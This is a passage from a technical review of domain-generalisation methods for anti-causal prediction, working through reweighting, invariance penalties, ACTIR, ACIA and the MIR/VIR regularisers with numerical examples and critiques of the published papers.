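If V is colour in the running example, the colour matches the label in 85% of the pooled data. Each matching example gets a weight of 0.25 / 0.425 = 0.59, and each mismatched one gets 0.25 / 0.075 = 3.33. In the weighted data, colour matches the label half the time and shape still matches the label 75% of the time, so the best predictor uses only shape.

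Reweighting changes the training distribution but doesn't constrain φ. The features may still encode colour, although using it doesn't improve the classifier's predictions on the reweighted data. If someone later refits the final classifier on unweighted data, it can start using colour again. Successful training with an invariance penalty would remove the colour information from φ.

The choice of V determines what the weighting corrects. If V is the environment rather than the colour, every weight in the running example is 1, because both labels are equally common in both environments. Weighting by environment removes label shift, but it doesn't remove the correlation between a cue and the label within each environment.

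Large weights also make training noisier, since a few rare examples dominate the loss. With two equally common labels and a cue that matches the label in a fraction p of cases, weighting reduces the effective sample size to about 4p(1 − p) times the original number of examples. This is 51% of the original at p = 0.85 and 4% at p = 0.99. At p = 1, as in the COVID-19 datasets that took each label from a separate source, there are no mismatched examples to weight.

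Makar and colleagues reduce this noise by adding an MMD penalty between the two values of V, computed on the weighted data without grouping by label. On unweighted data, the penalty would discourage the use of core features, because they are also associated with V when V predicts the label. After weighting, the core features are independent of V, so the penalty does not exclude them.

Often nobody has recorded the cue. In *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization*, Wang, Saxon and colleagues (2022) first estimate it with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to describe each image by a few hidden variables. From these variables they compute how likely each label is, and then match each image with images that have other labels but similar probabilities. Suppose there are ten labels and the hidden variables point to one of them with 90% probability. With one exact match per image,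 that probability falls to 46% in the resampled data. With four matches it is 19%, and with nine it is 10%, which is chance level. But more matches per image usually mean worse matches, so the number chosen is a compromise. For the autoencoder to identify the hidden variables, the number of labels times the number of environments also has to exceed the number of parameters that describe those variables' distribution.

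In *Learning Invariant Representations with a Nonparametric Nadaraya-Watson Head*, Wang, Nguyen and Sabuncu (2023) enforce the condition by controlling which training images the model compares an input with. They replace the final classifier with a Nadaraya–Watson head, which predicts a weighted average of the labels in a "support set" of training images. Images whose features are closer to the input's get more weight. During training, each support set comes from a single environment and contains every label equally often. For example, if each hospital leaves its own mark on its images, all the images in a support set have the same mark, so the mark cannot help the model choose between labels.

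One version of the method minimises only the prediction loss, so it has no λ to choose. In the running example, however, it would probably still learn colour, which predicts the label well within each training environment. A second version adds a penalty whenever support sets from different environments lead to different predictions for the same image. This version penalises colour, because colour implies a probability of 90% in one environment and 80% in the other. The condition it enforces is predictive invariance after balancing the labels.

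### Small batches and the constant representation

Conditional penalties need images for every combination of label and environment. In an example from Makar and colleagues, 10% of images have the rarer label, so a batch of 16 has only about two such images to split between environments. They suspect this is why a per-label MMD penalty did worse than their weighted one, which needs only two groups. The problem grows with the number of labels. FMoW, a dataset of satellite images, has 62 labels and five regions, so a batch would need at least 310 images to include every combination.

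Small groups also bias the penalty upward, because the squared difference between two sample means is positive on average even if the true means are equal. With n images in each group, the expected penalty in the running example is 0.02 + 0.5/n for colour and 0.75/n for shape. Shape has the larger sampling error because it follows the label less closely. With fewer than 13 images per group, the expected penalty is therefore higher for shape, the core feature, than for colour, the cue.

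This makes the constant representation more attractive. A constant has no sampling error, so its penalty is always zero, although its error rate is 50%. The table shows which values of λ make shape the best choice when φ can be colour, shape or a constant and the loss is the error rate.

| Images per group | Expected penalty on colour | Expected penalty on shape | Values of λ that select shape |
|---|---|---|---|
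| 10 | 0.070 | 0.075 | None |
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.030 | None |
| 50 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 6.7 to 16.7 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.0075 | 5.7 to 33 |
| Unlimited | 0.020 | 0 | Above 5 |

With 10 or 25 images per group, raising λ moves the model directly from relying on colour to predicting a constant. The same effect may have contributed to the collapse that Veitch and colleagues saw when the penalty was too strong. Correcting the penalty estimate for the expected sampling error would remove its upward bias, but the estimate from any one batch would still be noisy. With 25 images per group, the difference in average colour has a standard error of 0.1, which is as large as the true difference.

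Larger batches help, as does drawing the same number of images for each combination of label and environment.

### Choosing λ without test data

The usual way to set a value like λ is to try several and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out data. If those data come from the training environments, this favours λ = 0, because colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time there and shape only 75%. Holding out one whole environment may not help, because colour is still correct 80% of the time in the second training environment. A model trained on the first environment alone would therefore score higher on the second if it used colour.

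Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggest using the largest λ that does not considerably raise the validation loss. This limits how much accuracy one can lose in familiar environments. But in the running example, dropping colour lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points, so anyone who tolerates a loss of only five would keep it. They also derive from theory that λ should be about √ξ, where ξ is the size of the largest shift in the cues that the model should withstand, measured against the cues' natural variation. This result holds for small shifts and for a version of their penalty based on the standard deviation of the loss. Using it still requires deciding how large a shift to expect.

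To select a model, Makar and colleagues measure each candidate's MMD on five held-out parts of the data, discard every model whose MMD differs significantly from zero, and choose the most accurate of the rest. Held-out data matters because a network can overfit the penalty as well as the labels, and its features may then look invariant only on the training images. In the running example, the procedure would reject a model that relies on colour if the held-out sets were large and the test compared environments within each label. With small sets, the significance test may fail to reject such a model, and the accuracy criterion would then favour it.

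## What do methods designed for the anti-causal case add?

The penalties described so far are meant to remove environment cues from φ(X). Jiang and Veitch's method for anti-causal data, ACTIR (Anti-Causal Transportable and Invariant Representation), keeps the cues in a separate part of the representation. A model can then use them again once a few labelled examples show how they behave in a new environment. A later method by Behnam and Wang, ACIA (Anti-Causal Invariant Abstractions), is meant to remove the cues in two stages and draws on a more abstract theory of causation.

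### What ACTIR assumes

ACTIR relies on the causal model described earlier for the eye clinics. An unrecorded factor Z affects the image, an unobserved common cause U links Z to the label, and environments differ only in the distribution of U:

P_e(X, Y, Z) = Σ_u P(X, Y, Z | U = u) · Q_e(u).

In the running example, Z is the colour, and U can have four values, one for each combination of label and colour. Q_e gives the two matching combinations a total probability of 90% in the first training environment, 80% in the second and 10% in the test environment.

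The image then has a part that Z affects and a part that it does not. Jiang and Veitch also assume that the unaffected part does not influence the affected part. In a photograph, for example, one can usually change the object without changing the background. An X-ray machine that sets its exposure automatically would violate the assumption, because denser lungs would change the brightness of the whole image.

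### The stable part and the adaptable part

The model's prediction in environment e, expressed in log-odds, is

f_e(X) = g(X) + M_e h(X).

The functions g and h are the same in every environment, and only the linear weights M_e change. If we code + as 1 and − as −1 in the running example, the ideal solution is g = 1.10 × shape and h = colour, with M_e equal to 2.20 in the first training environment, 1.39 in the second and −2.20 in the test environment. Because shape and colour are independent given the label, g + M_e h is the best predictor in each environment. If label frequencies also change, M_e h can correct for this as long as h includes a constant.

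Nobody tells the model which features belong in g and which in h. It has to work this out from two requirements. The sum f_e should be as accurate as possible in every training environment, and g and h should be independent given the label:

g(X) ⊥ h(X) | Y.

Jiang and Veitch call this second requirement an observable signature of the causal structure. It follows from the graph, because every open path between the two parts of the image runs through Y. Checking it requires no record of Z, whereas the penalty that Veitch and colleagues used for counterfactual invariance requires a record of Z for every training example.

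Testing conditional independence is hard in general, so ACTIR uses a simpler consequence of it. If A and B are independent given D, then

E[A · (B − E[B | D])] = 0.

Here A is g, B is M_e h, and D is the label. For each example in an environment, the program subtracts the average of M_e h for that label, multiplies the result by g, and averages the products. The penalty is the absolute value of this average. Suppose g is the best pooled predictor, 1.10 × shape + 1.73 × colour, h is colour, and M_e is 1. The average is then 0.62 in the first environment and 1.11 in the second. If g uses only shape, the average is zero in both.

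### How the parts of the objective work together

Let R_e be the average loss in environment e. ACTIR looks for a network that minimises

Σ_e [α · R_e(g + M_e h) + (1 − α) · R_e(g)],

where each M_e in turn minimises R_e(g + M_e h) plus λ times the signature penalty. Problems of this kind, with one minimisation inside another, are called bi-level.

Each ingredient rules out a different wrong solution. If g were constant and h contained both shape and colour, every f_e would be optimal and the signature would hold trivially, but g alone would have a high loss. If g were colour and h were shape, the signature would also hold, but no fixed weight on colour can be right in both environments. If g used both features and h were colour, the sum could be optimal and g would be accurate, but the signature would fail.

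The choice of α matters. In the running example, with cross-entropy as the loss, a predictor that uses only shape has an average loss of 0.562, the best pooled predictor has 0.354, and the best predictor for each environment has 0.346. The intended solution therefore scores 0.346α + 0.562(1 − α). A model that puts the pooled predictor in g and sets every M_e to zero scores 0.354 and incurs no signature penalty. The intended solution has the lower score only if α is above 0.96.

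The practical algorithm makes the pooled solution less attractive. Solving for M_e exactly at every step would be slow, so Jiang and Veitch train M_e together with the network and penalise the squared gradient of its loss, as IRM does. This penalises the uncorrected pooled predictor for the same non-zero slopes as IRMv1 does. The intended solution has zero gradient in both environments.

### Why the signature does not guarantee the right split

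Jiang and Veitch point out that the signature is necessary but not sufficient, and that several pairs of g and h may satisfy all the requirements. If colour matched the label 85% of the time in both training environments, g could use both shape and colour while h stayed constant. Every f_e would be optimal, and the signature would hold. They leave open whether sufficiently diverse training environments would guarantee the right answer.

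The simplified check also misses some violations, because it only measures the within-label covariance between g and h averaged across labels. Suppose that g and M_e h are each +1 or −1 equally often, always equal for ill patients and always opposite for healthy ones. The covariance is +1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, so the average is zero if the labels are balanced, even though h and the label together determine g.

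If the causal assumptions are wrong, relying on the signature can steer learning away from the right answer. With automatic exposure, the true core features and image brightness would be dependent given the disease, so the penalty would discourage the correct split. Jiang and Veitch give their own counterexample, in which ACTIR fails because the data violate its assumptions.

In the Colored MNIST experiment, however, the split was close to the intended one. The two units reserved for g had about the same distribution of activations for both colours, while some of the other units changed sharply with colour. The model received no colour labels, but the data satisfied the signature by construction.

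### Adapting with a few labels

ACTIR keeps the network fixed and adjusts only the linear layer on top of it in a new environment. Jiang and Veitch did this with as few as ten labelled examples and 20 training steps.

In the running example, this means learning one number, the weight on colour. If colour matches the label 10% of the time, a random sample of ten has more matches than mismatches only about once in 7,000 samples, so ten labels are almost always enough to show that the cue has reversed. If colour matches 60% of the time, mismatches outnumber matches in about 17% of samples, and the model may learn a weight with the wrong sign. Small samples are therefore most useful when colour matches the label either very often or very rarely, which is also when using colour helps most.

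Labelled examples can also reveal when a cue has started to depend directly on shape. Stable Feature Boosting adapts without labels, so this change can cause it to adapt incorrectly.

### ACIA's kernels and interventions

The theory behind ACIA describes causal relations with kernels. A kernel is a rule that takes what is known about a situation and returns the probability of each possible event. Behnam and Wang give a small example in which the label Y, the environment E and the observation X each take one of two values. The table shows the probability that X = 1.

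| | E = 0 | E = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Y = 0 | 20% | 40% |
| Y = 1 | 60% | 80% |

The whole table is a kernel, written K_S(ω, A), where ω is the known situation, A is the event, and S is the set of environments considered. If S contains both environments and they are equally common, the probabilities become 30% for Y = 0 and 70% for Y = 1.

An intervention replaces some of these probabilities. A hard (or perfect) intervention sets a variable regardless of its usual causes, while a soft (or imperfect) one preserves some of their influence. In Behnam and Wang's coloured digits, for example, 75% of even digits are red in one environment. A hard intervention makes all of them red, while a soft one of half strength mixes the two rules and makes 87.5% red.

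Behnam and Wang argue that kernels make an explicit causal graph unnecessary and cover both kinds of intervention. Their method still requires knowing which variable is the label, which is the observation and which is the environment, and it assumes the structure Y → X ← E. They leave more complex structures, such as mixtures of causal and anti-causal relations, to future work. Their classification of ACTIR as limited to perfect interventions seems too strict, because ACTIR's environments differ in the distribution of U, which can change how often a colour accompanies a label without fixing the colour.

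The small example also shows that Y can have the same effect on X in both environments even when no informative feature of X is stable. Changing Y from 0 to 1 raises the probability that X = 1 by 40 percentage points in both environments. Behnam and Wang describe ACIA's task as extracting this constant effect while removing the influence of E. But X has only two values, so φ(X) either distinguishes them or is constant. If it distinguishes them, its distribution given Y = 0 differs between the environments, because the probability that X = 1 is 20% in one and 40% in the other. Only a constant φ satisfies conditional invariance here.

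Behnam and Wang overlook this difference in their derivation of the kernel's form, where they state that X ⊥ E | Y holds for the raw observation. That contradicts both the table and the graph, in which E is a direct cause of X. If it were true, there would be no environment cues to remove. They use the resulting independence property to motivate their first regulariser, but the regulariser does not depend on it. A penalty on φ(X) makes sense because X itself is not invariant.

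### The two levels and the min-max objective

ACIA passes the image through two networks. The low-level representation φ_L is supposed to capture everything that the label and the environment contribute to the image. The high-level representation φ_H takes the output of φ_L and is supposed to keep only what is stable. A linear classifier C then makes the prediction. The objective is to

minimise over C, φ_L and φ_H the maximum over environments e of [R_e(C ∘ φ_H ∘ φ_L) + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂].

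R₁ and R₂ each cover all the environments at once, so the maximum affects only the prediction loss, where it makes the model concentrate on the training environment in which it does worst. This does not by itself exclude cues such as colour. In the running example, colour has a lower error than shape in both training environments, so R₁ and R₂ have to remove it. The training algorithm in Behnam and Wang's appendix leaves out the maximum and adds the regularisers to an ordinary classification loss.

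### Testing the first regulariser

The purpose of R₁ is to make high-level features independent of the environment given the label. Let m_e(y) be the average high-level feature vector for label y in environment e, and let μ(y) be the frequency of the label. The main text of the paper defines

R₁ = Σ ‖ Σ_y μ(y) · m_e(y) − Σ_y μ(y) · m_e′(y) ‖, summed over pairs of environments e and e′.

We can test this definition on the running example, a check that Behnam and Wang do not make. With colour coded as 1 for + and 0 for −, the two averages are

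½ × 0.90 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.50 and ½ × 0.80 + ½ × 0.20 = 0.50.

The penalty on colour is zero because the formula averages over labels before it takes the norm, so the differences of +0.1 and −0.1 within the two labels cancel. As printed, R₁ therefore gives no penalty to a representation that stores shape and colour as separate features. A linear classifier can combine these features into the best pooled predictor, which is the same solution that ordinary training finds.

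The same cancellation occurs in Behnam and Wang's coloured digits. Even digits are red 75% of the time in one environment and 25% in the other, and odd digits follow the opposite pattern. With red coded as 1, the difference in mean colour between the environments is +0.5 for each even digit and −0.5 for each odd one. About 49% of the digits are even, so the printed formula gives a penalty of only about 0.008 on the colour.

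The appendix has a different formula:

R₁ = Σ_y Σ ‖ m_e(y) − m_e′(y) ‖, again summed over pairs of environments.

This version takes the norm separately for each label, so nothing cancels. If we count each pair of environments once, the penalty on colour is 0.2 in the running example and 5 in the coloured digits. The algorithms in the appendix also use this version, and it matches the verbal description in the main text. The paper's companion web page, *The Theoretical Framework*, repeats the version in which terms cancel. In their conference slides, Behnam and Wang write the formula for a single label and say they implement it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The table applies all three versions to the running example, counting pairs the same way.

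| Version of R₁ | Penalty on colour | Penalty on shape |
|---|---|---|
| Main text: average over labels, then take the norm | 0 | 0 |
| Appendix: take the norm for each label, then add | 0.2 | 0 |
| Slides: KL divergence for each label, then add | 0.07 | 0 |

The printed formula is probably a notation error, since the algorithms and the verbal description agree. The quick-start example on Behnam and Wang's project page calls a ready-made training step, so it does not show which version the software computes. The example also joins the two environments' data end to end without turning on shuffling. PyTorch, the library it uses, does not shuffle by default, so almost every batch would contain data from only one environment. A penalty computed within such a batch could not compare environments unless the training step stores averages from earlier batches.

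The appendix version penalizes differences between means, so it has the weaknesses of such penalties, including bias when groups are small. Behnam and Wang used batches of 32 images. With ten digits and two environments, that averages 1.6 images per combination of digit and environment.

The penalty weight λ₁ may also be too small. In the running example, dropping colour raises the average cross-entropy by 0.208 and lowers the appendix version of R₁ by 0.2, so the objective favours dropping colour only if λ₁ exceeds about 1. Counting each pair of environments in both orders would halve this threshold. Behnam and Wang set λ₁ to about 0.018 for three of their four datasets and to 0.5 for the fourth. A small weight may be enough for their coloured digits, where the label is the digit and colour adds nothing for a model that classifies digits well. It would not be enough where the core features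 leave real uncertainty about the label.

Their convergence theorem makes this problem worse because it requires λ₁ and λ₂ to shrink at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. The advantage of using colour does not shrink as data accumulate, so with enough data, training would favour a model that uses it. The theorem also assumes the objective is convex in the parameters, which is not true in general for networks with several layers.

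### What the second regulariser does

R₂ is supposed to align the representation with the causal structure. In the main text, it compares the average label predicted from the features with the average label after an intervention on the label. The purpose of this comparison is unclear, since intervening on the label just sets it to the chosen value.

In the appendix, R₂ compares P(y | z) with P(y | do(z)) in each environment, where z is the high-level representation and do(z) means forcing it to take a given value. The representation depends only on the image, and editing an X-ray does not change whether the patient is ill. Behnam and Wang similarly prove that interventions on X leave Y unchanged. P(y | do(z)) therefore equals the base rate P(y). In the running example, an image with a + shape has label + with probability 75%, against a base rate of 50%, so R₂ would penalise shape. Only a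 representation that carries no information about the label would avoid the penalty.

The suggested implementation instead adds noise to the input as a stand-in for an intervention and encourages consistent predictions. This may make a model less sensitive to small disturbances, but it does not target differences between environments. The colour of a whole digit is still easy to recognise under pixel noise, so a model that relies on colour could still make consistent predictions.

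### What ACIA's bounds assume

Behnam and Wang's main generalisation bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss measured in the new environment ≤ highest expected loss in any training environment + O(√(log(1/δ) / n_test)),

where n_test is the number of test examples. The last term covers only the chance variation in the test sample. The proof assumes that the high-level features satisfy conditional invariance in the new environment as well as in the training ones. The bound therefore describes what follows from successful invariance, and it does not show that training achieves it.

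Even perfect invariance does not guarantee the bound if label frequencies change. The earlier classifier, which misses 10% of ill patients and gives a false alarm for 30% of healthy ones, has error rates of 20% and 18% at training hospitals where 50% and 60% of patients are ill. Where only 10% are ill, its error rate rises to 28%, however large the test sample is. According to the proof, such differences fall into an extra error term that approaches zero with appropriate regularisation, but regularisation cannot change how common a disease is. The bound does hold if the new label frequencies are a weighted average of those in the training environments.

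A second theorem bounds the distance between a new environment and the training mixture by δ₁ + δ₂. Behnam and Wang define δ₁ as the violation of invariance at the high level and δ₂ as the violation at the low level. The proof, however, uses δ₂ as a bound on the change in label frequencies, and invariance at neither level implies such a bound. If we instead define δ₂ as that change, the result is close to the earlier decomposition of a change in error into a part from label shift and a part from non-invariant features.

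They also give a lower bound on the gap between test and training loss, equal to a certain difference between kernels with and without an intervention on X. This bound cannot hold in general, because if the new hospital had the same distribution as the training hospital, the gap would be zero, but the difference between the kernels could still be large.

### Whether two levels help

Behnam and Wang say that a single level cannot balance detail against invariance. In their slides, they compare the low level to a microphone that records a voice and background noise, and the high level to noise cancellation that leaves only the voice. In the paper, they justify the two levels more specifically. The low level is meant to capture how the data respond to interventions, and the high level is meant to act as an information bottleneck, which passes on only what is relevant to the label.

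ACIA's objective does not enforce this split between φ_L and φ_H. The prediction loss and both regularisers depend on the output of φ_H ∘ φ_L, which is a single network, so ACIA has the same form as an ordinary network with a conditional penalty and a second regulariser. Earlier layers of an ordinary network can also keep details that later layers discard. Nothing in the objective rewards φ_L for keeping environment information, and because all the parts train together, the penalty can remove that information from φ_L's output too. A separate algorithm for constructing φ_L updates its weights by gradient descent, but its loss is not specified.

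Other parts of the paper contradict what the microphone comparison suggests. The theorem with δ₁ and δ₂ requires the low-level features to have the same distribution given the label in every environment. If they did, any function of them would also be invariant, and the high level would have no variation between environments left to remove. One of the reported metrics also measures how much the low-level features vary between environments, and lower values are considered better.

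Behnam and Wang also mention that some hospital-specific details may be medically relevant, and suggest that the low-level features can preserve them. But ACIA's classifier receives only the high-level features, so these details can affect a prediction only if they pass through φ_H. In ACTIR, by contrast, the environment-dependent part h contributes directly to the prediction, with weights that can differ between hospitals.

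Two-dimensional plots of the coloured-digit features show some influence of colour at the low level and clearer separation of the digits at the high level. This fits Behnam and Wang's account, but later layers of most successful classifiers should separate the classes better than earlier ones. Training a single network of the same total depth with the same penalties could show whether the two levels matter, but Behnam and Wang do not include such a network among the ten methods they compare with ACIA.

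## Can unlabelled data from many environments help?

The penalties for conditional invariance compare images that share a label, so they need labelled images from several environments. In medicine, a label may require a specialist's time or an invasive test, whereas hospitals often have large archives of unlabelled scans. Whether those scans can help depends on the causal direction.

### Why the causal direction matters

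Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The unlabelled ones improve the estimate of P(X), but predicting Y requires P(Y | X), so they help only if P(X) carries information about P(Y | X). Schölkopf and colleagues assume that a causal mechanism and the distribution of its inputs carry no information about each other. If X causes Y, the mechanism is P(Y | X) and its input distribution is P(X), so unlabelled examples don't help. For example, we would learn nothing about how altitude affects temperature by recording the altitude of another thousand weather stations.

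If Y causes X, the mechanism is P(X | Y), and the unlabelled data follow a mixture:

P(X) = Σ_y P(X | y) · P(y).

Suppose a blood marker is usually near 2 in healthy patients and near 6 in ill ones. A histogram of unlabelled measurements then has two humps, which suggests a threshold of about 4. A few labels are enough to show which hump contains the ill patients.

Schölkopf and colleagues tested this idea on other researchers' published results. Before analysing the results, they judged seven of the 31 regression datasets to be anti-causal and nine to be causal. Unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven anti-causal datasets (p = 0.0156) and usually made little difference in the causal ones (p = 0.65). With seven datasets, 0.0156 is the smallest p-value their test can produce. The causal result is weaker evidence, because a test on nine datasets could easily miss a small benefit.

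*Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption* (von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues, 2019) points out that unlabelled data can have some value even in the causal direction. The data show which values of X are common, and therefore where a model that cannot fit everything most needs to be accurate.

Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning*, calculate how much unlabelled data help when the form of the distributions is known. If X causes Y, the excess loss shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of labelled examples. If Y causes X and all the data come from one distribution, it shrinks in proportion to 1/(m + n), where n is the number of unlabelled examples. The second rate requires that only one combination of label frequencies and distributions of X for each label could have produced the unlabelled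 data. The running example fails this requirement because its unlabelled data provide only three independent numbers (how often shape is +, how often colour is +, and how often the two agree), while there are five unknowns (the label frequency and the rate of each of the two features under each label).

Data from a single environment may not reveal the causal direction. Ha and Chen (2025) show in *When few labeled target data suffice* that any linear regression model with normally distributed variables in which X causes Y produces the same data as some model in which Y causes X. The two models differ only when something disturbs X, because the disturbance carries over to Y only in the first model.

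### Penalising the directions that shift

Saengkyongam, Gamella and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-causal domain generalization*, use this difference to learn from unlabelled data. They assume that

X = f(Y, U, noise) + ε_e,

where U is an unobserved common cause of Y and X, and ε_e is a disturbance from environment e. The disturbance is independent of everything else in the model, and only its distribution varies between environments. One example is the scanner that makes every image brighter. P(Y | X) can still change, because a given brightness means something different on a scanner that adds more.

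If a scanner adds 0.5 to a measurement, the average rises by 0.5 among both ill and healthy patients, and therefore by 0.5 overall. Unlabelled images are enough to measure this change.

The method fits a linear predictor β·X with labelled data from a few environments and unlabelled data from many. It minimises

average of (Y − β·X)² + γ βᵀHβ,

where the matrix H records how X varies between environments and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Saengkyongam and colleagues propose two versions of H:

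- Mean-based invariant regularisation (MIR) uses the covariance matrix of the environments' average observations. The penalty βᵀHβ is then the variance of the average prediction across environments.
- Variance-based invariant regularisation (VIR) uses the average of (G_e − Ḡ)², where G_e is the covariance matrix of X in environment e and Ḡ is the average of these matrices.

Both versions have the same closed-form solution:

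β = (E[XXᵀ] + γH)⁻¹ E[XY].

The labelled data supply the two expectations, and the unlabelled data supply H. With γ = 0, this is ordinary least squares.

VIR is more complicated than a penalty on changes in the variance of the prediction, but the simpler penalty can miss instability that VIR detects. Saengkyongam and colleagues give an example with two uncorrelated measurements, whose variances are 2 and 1 in one environment and 1 and 2 in another. Their sum has a variance of 3 in both, so the simpler penalty is zero. In a new environment with variances of 3 and 1, the variance of the sum rises to 4. VIR does penalise the sum, because squaring each matrix before averaging prevents the changes from cancelling.

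MIR has no such protection. If the environments shift one measurement up and another down by the same amount, their sum stays the same and is not penalised. Ruling out every such combination of d measurements takes at least d + 1 environments, as with the earlier sums of cues. Unlabelled data is useful here because adding an environment then requires no new labels.

### A worked example

Suppose the label Y has mean 0 and variance 1, and there are two measurements:

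X₁ = Y + noise with variance 1,
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 0.25 + an environment shift.

The shift is constant within each environment, and it has mean 0 and variance 0.25 across environments. X₂ is the more precise measurement, but only X₁ is stable. For MIR, H has a single non-zero entry, 0.25, which belongs to X₂. The closed form becomes

β = [[2, 1], [1, 1.5 + 0.25γ]]⁻¹ (1, 1).

Least squares gives the weights (0.25, 0.5), and MIR with γ = 10 gives (0.43, 0.14). As γ increases further, the weights approach (0.5, 0), the weights of the best predictor that uses only X₁.

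To find how these predictors do elsewhere, Saengkyongam and colleagues split the expected squared error in environment e into two parts:

R_e(β) = R₀(β) + βᵀM_eβ.

R₀ is the error without any disturbance, and M_e is the average of ε_eε_eᵀ. There is no cross term because the disturbance is independent of the rest of the model, whose variables have mean zero. In the example,

R₀(β) = (1 − β₁ − β₂)² + β₁² + 0.25β₂²,

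and the disturbance adds β₂² times the average squared shift. The table gives the total.

| Predictor | Weights on X₁ and X₂ | Squared shift 0.25 (training) | Squared shift 2.75 | Squared shift 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.25, 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 2.69 |
| MIR, γ = 10 | 0.43, 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Limit of large γ | 0.50, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The middle column illustrates the worst-case theorem for MIR. Let M̄ be the average of M_e over the labelled training environments. The theorem considers every new environment with

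M_e = M̄ + A, where 0 ⪯ A ⪯ γH.

(A ⪯ γH means that γH − A is positive semidefinite, so A adds no more disturbance in any direction than γH does.) Among all linear predictors, MIR has the lowest worst-case error over these environments. The worst choice of A is γH, which adds βᵀ(γH)β to the error. This equals the penalty, so minimising the penalised training loss also minimises the worst-case error. In the example, γ = 10 covers squared shifts up to 0.25 + 10 × 0.25 = 2.75. Covering a squared shift of 10 would take γ = 39.

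The same theorem holds for VIR with its own H, but γ is harder to interpret there. H contains squared variances, so multiplying every measurement by 10 makes the same value of γ a hundred times stronger relative to E[XXᵀ].

The guarantee covers only directions in which the training environments differed. If a new scanner disturbed X₁ as well, with a squared shift of 10, the error would be 0.88 for least squares, 2.21 for MIR and 3.00 for the predictor that uses only X₁. The penalty moves weight onto measurements that were stable in training, so it increases the error if one of them later shifts.

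If the disturbance is a constant shift and unlabelled data from the new environment are available, subtracting each environment's average from X₂ is a better option than MIR. This removes the shift completely, and least squares on the centred data has an error of 0.17 in every environment. MIR is for cases where a model has to make predictions before there are enough data from a new environment to estimate that average.

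Saengkyongam and colleagues extend the method to images and signals by applying the penalty to the final linear layer of a network. The disturbance then has to be additive in the network's features, and a disturbance that is additive in the pixels may not be. Non-linear features can also hide a shift. Chen and Bühlmann (2020), in *Domain adaptation under structural causal models*, give an example in which the disturbance is +1 in training and −1 in the target environment. Matching the averages of weighted sums of the measurements gave a squared error of 0.086. When they replaced each measurement with its absolute value before matching, the error was 0.667, worse than ignoring the measurements (0.200). Taking absolute values makes the two disturbances look alike but reverses the relation to the label.

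### The light tunnel and the stroke-volume data

In their first experiment, Saengkyongam and colleagues used a light tunnel, a physical apparatus in which sensors measure light from a lamp with red, green and blue channels. They tried to infer the brightness setting of one channel from six sensor readings while a second channel disturbed the readings. They divided the second channel's range into six equal intervals and treated each interval as an environment. They held out one environment at a time and trained on the other five, of which three to five had labels. They repeated this for all six combinations of target channel and disturbing channel.

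They compared MIR with three methods that use only labelled data:

- Ridge regression on the pooled data, which penalises all weights equally.
- Anchor regression, which penalises differences in the model's residuals between environments.
- GroupDRO, which minimises the error in the worst training environment.

MIR's error was lower than or similar to that of every alternative in all six combinations, and its advantage was largest when only three environments had labels. Saengkyongam and colleagues chose γ by holding out each labelled training environment in turn. They also ran an "oracle" version that chose γ using the test environment's labels. The two versions often had similar errors, though the oracle was noticeably better for some combinations.

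The apparatus satisfies the method's main assumption, because light from one channel does not change the setting of another. The second experiment was a harder test that used medical data. The task was to estimate stroke volume, the amount of blood the heart pumps per beat, from the pressure wave in an artery. The data came from 128 surgical patients, with an average of 362 eight-second segments per patient, and each patient counted as an environment. A network trained on simulated pressure waves turned each segment into 140 features, and the methods differed only in how they fitted a linear predictor to these features.

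Patients differ in their usual stroke volume, which violates the assumption that the environment does not affect Y. Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore subtracted each patient's averages from both the features and the stroke volume, and predicted only the variation around the patient's average. Subtracting the averages removes all mean shifts, which would make the anchor regression penalty zero, so they left out anchor regression and used VIR. The subtraction also makes the task easier than predicting for a new patient, because they computed the held-out patient's average features from the whole recording. A doctor would need a separate calibration measurement to recover absolute values.

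They tested on one patient at a time and gave the methods labels from 20, 50, 80 or all 127 of the others. VIR had a lower average error than ridge regression and GroupDRO in all four cases, and the difference was largest when few patients had labels. When all 127 had labels, VIR also had lower errors on the patients who were hardest to predict.

A strong penalty can reduce large errors just by shrinking every prediction towards zero. To check for this, Saengkyongam and colleagues computed the rank correlation between predicted and true variations for each patient. The median was around 0.8 for both VIR and ridge regression, and they concluded that VIR's robustness did not make it worse at tracking the variations. But halving every prediction leaves a rank correlation unchanged, so the result does not show whether VIR's lower error came from more stable features or from smaller predictions.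 Rescaling the ridge predictions by a constant chosen on the training patients would help distinguish these explanations.

Stroke volume also varies more in some patients than in others, which is why each patient's error was divided by the variance of that patient's stroke volume. Centring does not remove this difference in variance, which changes the covariance of the features that respond to stroke volume, so VIR probably penalises some real signal.

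The oracle version of VIR still had a considerably lower error than the ordinary one, and Saengkyongam and colleagues describe choosing γ as an open problem. The worked example suggests that the choice is difficult because the best γ depends on how large the next shift will be, while held-out training patients show only how large past shifts were.

### When the label shifts too

If unlabelled scans become brighter on average, the scanner may have changed or more patients may be ill. The earlier method for estimating label frequencies attributes the whole change to the patients, while MIR attributes it to the scanner. Unlabelled data alone may not show which explanation is right.

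If the label's average varies between environments, MIR penalises every feature that responds to the label. Suppose that in the worked example a quarter of the label's variance is between environments, independently of the shift in X₂. The entries of H are then 0.25 for X₁, 0.5 for X₂ and 0.25 for their covariance. With γ = 10, the weights fall from (0.43, 0.14) to (0.18, 0.06), and the error in the training environments rises from 0.38 to 0.62. As γ increases, both weights approach zero.

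Chen and Bühlmann analysed a method similar to MIR with two environments and an unlimited γ. It requires the average prediction to be the same in a labelled training environment and an unlabelled target environment. They calculated the squared error in the target environment for three small linear models.

| Model | Least squares on training data | Matching average predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes observation, no label shift | 2.600 | 0.086 |
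| Label causes observation, with label shift | 0.200 | 4.066 |
| Observation causes label | 0.200 | 16.333 |

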